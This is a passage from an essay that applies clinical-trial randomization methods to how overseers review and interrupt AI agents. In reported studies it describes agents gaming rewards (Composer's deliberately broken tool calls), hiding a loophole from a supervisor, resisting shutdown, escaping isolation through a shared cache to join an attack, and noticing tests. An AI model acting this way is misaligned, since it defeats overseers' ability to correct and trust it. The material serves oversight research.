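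These sums are also approximate because a review can change the value of later ones. Suppose ten of the lookups each fetch a record that the agent then changes. Reviewing one of these lookups catches some of the mistakes that reviewing the write would catch, so the value of reviewing the write falls from 0.6 to 0.45. If the overseer uses all its allowed reviews on these ten lookups and the ten writes, the gain is 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 points instead of 8. Reviewing ten other lookups with the ten writes would still gain 8.

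If the reviewer tires, each review makes all later ones a little less reliable, so the penalty the rule assigns to a review should depend on how many the reviewer has recently done. An exact solution would use backward induction, with the number of recent reviews as part of the history.

### The dosage variable in HeartSteps

The second version of HeartSteps, the walking app, used a penalty of this kind. The first trial had sent suggestions at random with a fixed probability. For the next trial, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns when to send them (*Personalized HeartSteps*, 2019). They had found in the first trial's data that another suggestion seemed to have less effect, and later step counts seemed lower, when a person had recently received many.

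The algorithm records recent suggestions in a *dosage* variable:

Xₜ₊₁ = 0.95Xₜ + Eₜ₊₁.

Eₜ₊₁ is 1 if the app has sent anything since the previous decision point and 0 otherwise. It counts both walking and "anti-sedentary" suggestions, because both can annoy people. Dosage starts at 0, and three suggestions in a row raise it to 1, then 1.95, then 2.85. If the app then sends nothing, dosage falls by 5% at each decision point and halves in just under three days. If the app sent something every time, dosage would approach 20.

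Dosage then sets the price of the next suggestion. Each night, the algorithm estimates

η(x) = γ[H(x, 0) − H(x, 1)],

where H(x, 1) is the total reward expected from later decision points if the app sends a suggestion now at dosage x, and H(x, 0) is the total if it doesn't. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the 30 minutes after a decision point. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. In the researchers' simulations, a value of 0.9 worked best.

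The app sends a suggestion with a probability equal to the estimated chance that its immediate effect exceeds η(x). The designers keep this probability between 10% and 80%. For example, suppose the estimated effect is 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If η is 0, the effect has an 84% chance of exceeding it, so the app sends the suggestion with the maximum probability of 80%. If recent suggestions have raised η to 0.10, the probability falls to 50%, and at 0.20 it falls to 16%. Dosage can also lower the estimate of the immediate effect.

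The algorithm doesn't measure annoyance, so it uses dosage as a proxy for delayed harm. To calculate H, it assumes that a suggestion affects later rewards only by raising dosage, and that the person's location, schedule and availability vary independently of what the app does. This is unrealistic, since an annoyed person may switch suggestions off. But fully modeling these effects would need far more data than one person's noisy step counts can provide.

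In simulations based on the first trial, 29 of 37 people got a higher total reward with this algorithm than with one that considered only the immediate reward. Accounting for dosage may not explain all of the improvement, because the new algorithm also used a centered treatment variable, which protects it from errors in predicting ordinary activity. The simulated people also responded to dosage as the algorithm defines it, so the simulations couldn't test whether that definition is right.

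The first eight participants in the new trial revealed two weaknesses. One person didn't walk more in response to suggestions, and the estimated effect fell below zero, yet the app kept sending suggestions with a probability of 20% to 40%. Another person responded well at first, but the response began to weaken around 10 July. The probability of a suggestion didn't start to fall until 16 July, about 30 decision points later. Liao and colleagues concluded that their proxy for delayed harm reacted too slowly.

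A later project replaces the count with an estimate of how people feel about the suggestions. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm for ADAPT, a nine-month trial of activity suggestions planned to start in autumn 2026. Every week, the algorithm estimates each participant's "perceived utility" from how much they use the app, whether they wear the tracker and complete surveys, and how helpful they say the suggestions are. In the model, poorly timed suggestions lower perceived utility, which later makes people feel worse about exercise. Because the signs of burden are weak and infrequent, the algorithm takes the formula for this estimate from an earlier trial and doesn't adjust it for each person.

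An overseer of agents could make the same change by replacing a count of recent approval requests with the share of planted errors that the reviewer catches. That share would distinguish an alert reviewer from a tired one who had received the same number of requests.

### The cost term in Oralytics

Oralytics is an app that works with an electric toothbrush and sends prompts that encourage people to brush well. It decides twice a day whether to send one. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain that each participant would provide only 140 decision points, too few to learn the long-term effects of prompts reliably. Their algorithm therefore maximizes an immediate reward from which they subtract a charge for burden:

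reward = brushing score − cost.

The score is the number of seconds of brushing, minus any time spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The cost depends on Ā, a weighted average of whether the app sent a prompt at each of the last 14 decision points. The most recent one has a weight of about 11% and the oldest about 4%. If the app sends a prompt now, the cost is the sum of two charges:

- ξ₁ if Ā is above 0.5 and the person's recent brushing score averages more than 111 seconds;
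- ξ₂ if Ā is above 0.8, however well the person brushes.

If the app sends no prompt, the penalty is zero. The designers assumed that people who already brush well get annoyed sooner, so the first penalty starts at a lower rate of prompting. They chose the sizes of ξ₁ and ξ₂ by simulation.

Recent prompts weigh more, so the same number of prompts can lead to different charges. Seven prompts at the last seven decision points give Ā = 0.63, which is high enough for the first charge, but seven prompts at the seven points before those give 0.37, which is too low.

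The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants for 70 days each. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues analyzed data from the 72 participants with usable data to check whether the algorithm had learned anything. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times as if prompts had no advantage in that situation, then compared the algorithm's estimates with those from the real trial. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues had developed this check for HeartSteps in *Did we personalize?* (2023).

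The trial's estimates suggested that, in some situations, the algorithm had really learned whether prompts helped. It learned that they helped in the evening for people who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It learned that they didn't help in the morning for people who had been brushing well, had received prompts 45% of the time and had opened the app. In a third situation, the algorithm also seemed to have learned that prompts helped, but similar patterns were common in simulations where prompts had no benefit.

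These results don't show whether the cost term worked. In all three situations, Ā was below 0.5, so neither charge applied. The charges probably applied rarely in the trial as a whole, since the app sent a prompt at only 34% of decision points. If prompts were independent, Ā would exceed 0.5 only about an eighth of the time. The limit on prompting came largely from another design choice, which set the probability of sending a prompt at 30% when the estimated benefit was zero. The analysis also doesn't show whether the app improved people's brushing, which the researchers planned to examine separately.

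Many of the prompts came too late. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked at the 1,808 half-day periods in which a participant both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. A late prompt still counts towards Ā and may annoy the person, but it can't improve the brushing session it was meant for.

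In the follow-up trial, the researchers fixed the frequency of prompts and let the timing adapt. The app has a 50% chance of sending a prompt each morning and each evening, or one a day on average. It schedules prompts by predicting when the person will brush. Among the first 20 people to finish, the scheduled time fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8% of cases, compared with 48.8% for the usual brushing times that participants had given. This comparison doesn't show whether people brushed better.

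Oralytics also had a safeguard against software errors. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) lists sending an unreasonable number of prompts in its most serious category of alarm. If the algorithm couldn't make a decision, the system could fall back on sending a prompt with 50% probability, which is more often than the working algorithm sent them. An overseer of agents also needs a default for such failures, but choosing at random would be a poor default for irreversible actions.

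### Spacing and caps in AgentTether

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) applies several of these limits to an AI agent. The system diagnoses why a run failed and gives the agent guidance for another attempt. It then monitors that attempt and intervenes if the agent repeats itself or departs from the guidance.

Reminders may be necessary because agents stop following guidance as a run goes on. In 173 new attempts with guidance only at the start, 71% of agents were still following all of it after 5 tool calls and fewer than half after 13. But too many reminders can distract an agent that is already making the right correction, so AgentTether limits them:

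- After each intervention, a cooldown prevents another one from following immediately.
- Reminders about unfinished corrections begin only after five steps and five tool calls, and the system sends at most three per run.
- It can repeat the same reminder only once.
- It stops intervening when the agent has made all the expected corrections.

The system also requires less evidence that the agent has departed from the guidance before intervening on a destructive action than on one that only gathers information. This has a similar effect to setting a lower penalty for interventions where mistakes do more damage.

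Zhao and colleagues tested AgentTether on retail, airline and banking tasks from τ-bench. The agent, Qwen3.7-max, had failed 123 of 261 tasks and got up to three more attempts at each of these:

| Help with the new attempts | Tasks repaired, out of 123 | Average time per task, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 16.3 |
| Guidance at the start | 74 | 13.5 |
| Guidance at the start and interventions during the run | 85 | 15.6 |

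Most of the improvement over unaided retries came from the guidance. Interventions during the run repaired 16 tasks that guidance alone did not, and failed to repair 5 that guidance alone did. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The interventions added about two minutes per task, or 24 minutes for each additional task repaired. These figures cover only tasks that the agent had already failed, so they don't show how the interventions would affect runs that would otherwise succeed.

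Nearly all the net gain came from banking, where interventions helped on 13 tasks and hurt on 3. The system intervened an average of 11.3 times on the tasks it helped and 29.3 times on those it hurt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated warnings about a necessary action made the agent change its plan instead of taking that action.

That is plausible, but the counts are weak evidence for it. The difference may reflect confounding by indication, because runs that are going badly trigger more interventions. The tasks that were hurt also used every attempt without being solved, while the others ended at the first success. If the counts include all attempts, 29.3 interventions over three attempts is about ten per attempt, no more than the helped tasks received in total. The experiment also had no version without the cooldown and caps, so it can't show whether those limits helped. Zhao and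 colleagues describe how to balance timely correction against excessive control as an open problem.

### Why a deployed rule should keep some randomness

If a rule stops reviewing lookups because the reviews aren't worthwhile, its records no longer show what such a review would achieve. If the developer then replaces the agent with a version that makes more mistakes in lookups, the records won't show that reviews have become worthwhile. Similarly, if a rule always reviews writes, its records can't show whether the agent has stopped needing those reviews.

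The health apps avoid this by never letting the probability of an intervention reach 0% or 100%. HeartSteps keeps it between 10% and 80%, Oralytics between 20% and 80%, and ADAPT between 10% and 90% after a first week at 50%. These limits let the algorithms keep learning as people change. They also preserve positivity, so researchers can use the data to evaluate other rules without very large weights. With a minimum probability of 10%, a single decision never has a weight above 10.

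A rule that randomizes will sometimes make decisions that seem wrong. In Oralytics, a participant for whom prompts never worked would still get about 28 of them in 70 days. In the invented run of 100 actions, if each review subtracts 0.3 points, reviewing only the writes gains 6 points and subtracts 3, for a net gain of 3. If the overseer instead reviews each write with a probability of 90% and every other action with a probability of 10%, it will review an average of 9 writes, 3 lookups and 6 searches. These 18 reviews gain 5.4 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 5.7 points and subtract 5.4, for a net gain of only 0.3.

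Most of that loss comes from reviewing searches. If the overseer randomizes only the writes and lookups, the net gain is 2.4 points. The overseer then learns nothing more about searches, which is acceptable if earlier data clearly show that reviewing them is useless. A lower minimum probability also reduces the number of reviews but slows learning. By the same calculation as for the phone-app trials, a minimum of 2% requires almost five times as many decisions as a minimum of 10%.

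Learning about burden can lower performance at first. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) describes simulations based on HeartSteps in which asking people for information could reduce their engagement. An algorithm that learned when to ask initially received less reward than one that never asked, but its total reward grew faster later on. A short deployment may end before the later gains make up for the early loss.

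Randomness can also make an algorithm appear to have learned something when it hasn't. An early run of lucky results makes the algorithm intervene more often in one situation, which affects the data it learns from. Ghosh and colleagues show a HeartSteps user whose estimated benefit from suggestions stayed above zero after the first few days, and warn that such a pattern can arise by chance.

Some reviews are too important to skip at random. An overseer can review every permanent deletion and randomize only the reviews of actions that someone could undo. HeartSteps has a similar fixed rule and never sends a suggestion to someone who seems to be driving. Evidence for dropping the reviews of deletions would then have to come from a test environment where a deletion does no harm.

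## Where does the comparison with patients break down?

An overseer can restart an agent from an earlier state, which no doctor can do with a patient. Most of the other differences make the medical methods harder to apply. Agents may learn from corrections, share files with one another, or become obsolete before a study of them ends.

### Agents that learn from interventions

In most of the experiments above, the agent stayed the same from one run to the next. If a developer keeps training an agent on its supervised runs, an intervention in one run can change how the agent behaves in later ones. This breaks the assumption that a run's outcome depends only on the interventions in that run.

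Orseau and Armstrong analysed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in; another learner might disable the off switch.

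An agent can also learn to seek interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that if shutdown gives a return of 0, an agent that expects a negative return does better by causing its own shutdown.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's actions. Whether the interruption distorts learning depends on how the agent updates its estimates. Q-learning's target is r + max Q(s′, a′), which assumes the best available action comes next. Sarsa, a similar method, uses r + Q(s′, a″), where a″ is the action that actually comes next.

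Suppose going outside earns no reward itself, but once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning gives going outside a value of 1 however often a person stops the robot, because the best available action is still to carry a box. Sarsa averages over the actions actually taken, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe-Sarsa, replaces a″ with an action drawn from the agent's own policy. The value of going outside then returns to 1 as that policy settles on the best action.

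The proof describes long-run behavior and requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. A person who always stopped the robot at the door would prevent it from learning what the trip is worth. The probability of interruption therefore has to start below 1 and rise slowly, much as positivity requires some chance of each choice. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but an agent that has permanently deleted a file can't return to the state where the file existed.

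Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, could be made safe as easily. Developers usually train language models with these methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* groups them with Sarsa as methods that are not safely interruptible but can sometimes be made so with a simple change.

Ignoring interventions has a disadvantage too. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested learners on a task with a loophole that gave extra reward. Before letting an agent act for real, a supervisor simulated its behaviour and aborted the run if the agent used the loophole. Q-learning, which ignores the interventions, kept trying to use the loophole and getting caught. In all 100 training runs, a method that maximized the reward actually received learned to behave well in the simulation and use the loophole when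 it acted for real. Langlois and Everitt prefer the Q-learning agent, despite its lower reward, because its fault is visible to the supervisor.

Cursor retrains Composer, its coding model, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Composer made fewer and fewer edits until they changed the reward. It also learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, because the developers were discarding examples with broken calls. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted runs from the training data can itself introduce a bias.

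An agent can also evade an intervention without any such training, so an assigned intervention may not take place. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses an experiment in which three of thirteen models kept solving problems 88% to 95% of the time after a warning that the next request would shut them down. Instructing them to allow shutdown lowered the rate to 0% and 2% for two of the models, but only to 72% for the third. Thorstad considers this weak evidence of a general tendency, partly because clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in another group's tests.

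### Looking inside the agent

The causal methods treat the agent as a black box, but researchers who have a model's weights can read and change its internal activity. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) uses an overseer's interventions to find the computation that went wrong.

The study examined agents that ask needless questions. For example, a user says to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which one even though there is only one. The overseer, standing in for a person, was a fixed rule that had access to the right answer. An independent annotator agreed closely with the rule (kappa 0.90). Only five of the thirteen candidate model families were suitable, because the method needs a model that sometimes asks needlessly and sometimes acts.

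For each model, the researchers found a direction in its internal activity that separated runs where it asked a question from runs where it acted. Pushing the activity along that direction turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions. The researchers tested random directions only with a weaker push, which changed almost nothing. The same weaker push along the learned direction changed 12% to 20% of cases in four model families and 75% in the fifth.

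They then applied the change to one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, only when its internal activity indicated that the request was clear and that it was about to ask anyway. In three tests of 200 new requests each, failures fell from 91 to 24, from 86 to 17, and from 95 to 16. The model also acted on a few more requests that were ambiguous. Simply telling it not to ask unnecessary questions led to more interventions in all three tests.

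This use of interventions has no close equivalent in a trial of a phone app, where researchers can't tell from a person's response to a suggestion which process in the brain to change. The result still comes from one-line laboratory tasks, and Zavattari and colleagues have not tried the method on records of real human oversight.

### Runs that affect one another

Medical trials usually assume that treating one patient doesn't change another's outcome. Agents that share files or memory can easily violate this assumption. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes. Two of the agents each had half the information they needed, and nobody told them that the store was shared. Both found the right answer in 49 of 50 trials, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher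 rebuilt the experiment, but they never did when the stores were private.

GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's notes in 50 of 50 trials when their instructions included the ordinary sentence "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only 1 of 50 without it. An experimenter therefore can't assume that runs are independent just because the agents don't know about each other. Abrahamsson and colleagues also describe an incident in July 2026, when agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI tests used a shared software cache to post messages to one another. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

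Corrections can also carry over from one task to the next. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns a user's corrections into lasting rules without retraining the model. On new tasks with no further corrections, GPT-5.6 Luna violated 34.7% of the user's preferences with these rules and 99.8% without any memory. If a trial randomized corrections separately in each task, the uncorrected tasks would benefit from earlier corrections too.

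Suppose ten agents share a set of notes, and reviewing an agent's work also corrects any mistakes in the notes. The agents succeed 60% of the time when no work is reviewed and 80% when all of it is (invented numbers). If a separate coin flip decides whether each agent is reviewed, the reviewed agents might succeed 74% of the time and the others 70%, because the others read the corrected notes. The trial would estimate a benefit of 4 percentage points instead of 20.

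*Cluster randomization* avoids this by assigning whole groups. The experimenter reviews every agent in some groups and none in the others, then compares the groups. This works if nothing passes between groups, but it provides less information per run, because outcomes within a group tend to be similar. If m is the number of runs in a group and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the required number of runs grows by a factor of

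1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten runs per group and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 1,000 runs are worth about 530 independent ones.

Statisticians have begun to adapt micro-randomized trials to cases where an intervention on one person affects others. Shi, Wu and Dempsey (2021) do this in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation*, using data from first-year medical residents at several institutions. Their later paper, *Estimating Time-Varying Direct and Indirect Causal Excursion Effects with Longitudinal Binary Outcomes* (2022), separates an intervention's direct effect on a person from its indirect effect on others in the same group. *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (2025) uses clustered randomization when effects also carry over in time. With agents, effects carry over whenever corrected notes remain in a shared store, so each group may need a fresh store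 at the start of the trial.

Groups are also the safer unit when copies of a model talk to each other. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies discuss a budget for 30 rounds, and the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire changed. About three quarters of the change also occurred when each copy reasoned alone for as long, so it is uncertain how much was due to conversation. Still, eight copies with a shared conversation history can't count as eight independent participants.

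### Estimates that age

A drug trial can guide treatment for decades because human bodies change slowly. An estimate for an agent applies to one model with one set of tools and instructions, and developers may replace the model within months, or within hours in Composer's case. Replacing the model breaks the assumption that future runs will resemble those in the trial.

An overseer can reuse the experimental design on a new model, including the decision points, outcome measures, test tasks and analysis code, as well as hypotheses about which actions are worth reviewing. But the overseer has to measure the rates of self-recovery, rescue and disruption again, along with the effect of each kind of review, and recalculate any threshold based on them. Zavattari and colleagues also found that some results carried over between models and others didn't. They found a direction that controlled needless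 questions in all five model families, but its location ranged from 55% to 81% of the way through the network. Their two rules for predicting where a targeted edit to the weights would work both failed on new models.

Old estimates can still make a new trial more precise. Suppose reviewing cancellations raised the old model's success rate by 6 points, with a standard error of 2, and that such effects typically shift by about 4 points when the model changes. As a forecast for the new model, the old estimate has a standard error of √(2² + 4²) = 4.5. If a small trial of the new model gives 1 point with a standard error of 3, weighting each figure by 1 divided by its squared standard error produces a combined estimate of about 2.6 points, with a standard error of 2.5. The new trial gets more than two thirds of the weight. The typical shift of 4 points is a guess until the overseer has measured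 how the effect changes over several model replacements.

### Rare disasters

A success rate counts a deleted customer database the same as a wrong answer. An intervention rule can therefore raise the success rate while allowing more disasters, so trials should record serious harm separately.

Most trials are too small to measure the risk of a rare disaster. If no disaster occurs in n runs, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. The retail experiment had 2,280 runs per agent, so the limit would be 1 in 760. At that rate, a shop with 100,000 requests a month could still have about 130 disasters a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a review halves the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, a trial would need about 470,000 runs with the review and as many without it. More frequent warning signs, such as attempts to delete records without permission, are easier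 to study, but preventing them may not prevent the worst outcomes.

### Actions that should always get a review

The ethical principle of *equipoise* allows medical researchers to assign treatments at random only while there is genuine uncertainty about which is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that this uncertainty should exist among experts as a group, so a trial can be ethical even if an individual doctor has a preference. The trial should stop if early results settle the question.

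By this standard, an overseer can decide at random whether to review a catalogue search, since a review could help, do nothing or disrupt the run. There is no such uncertainty about letting an agent delete a live database unchecked. Patients also consent to take part in a trial, whereas a customer whose records are at risk may not know that one is under way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy agents to set intervention thresholds in proportion to the severity of the detected problem.

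Always reviewing an action violates positivity. Suppose every deletion is reviewed, and runs with a deletion succeed 95% of the time. Without the review, their success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the effect of the review could be anything from −5 to +95 points, and more runs would not narrow that range as long as every deletion is still reviewed.

The overseer can still compare different kinds of review, just as medical researchers compare a new drug with the standard one when a placebo would be unethical. For example, the overseer could randomly assign each deletion to one reviewer or two. This would show how much the second reviewer adds, but not how much a single reviewer helps compared with no review.

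### Simulation as a partial substitute

An overseer can still randomly withhold reviews of deletions in a test copy of the system, but the result applies to real use only if the agent and its surroundings behave the same way in both. Jackson and colleagues note that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so a simulation may be more reliable for a file deletion than for a dispute with a customer.

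A language model can also stand in for the environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one that predicts what an agent will observe after each action. Its developers tried training it by asking a judge whether its predictions could plausibly have come from a real environment, but this barely worked, mainly because the judge rejected too many good predictions. They chose a method in which part of the reward comes from fixed rules that check correctness, which makes it harder for the model to exploit a judge's biases. A plausible prediction can still be wrong about whether a backup exists, and the harm from an unreviewed deletion depends on that.

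Agents may also behave differently in a trial because they suspect they are being tested. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor developer Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell when its environment is fake.

An overseer can check a simulation on actions that are safe to randomize in both the test copy and real use. If reviewing changes of address has the same effect in both, the simulated estimate for reviewing deletions becomes more credible. If the effects differ, the overseer has no good reason to trust that estimate.
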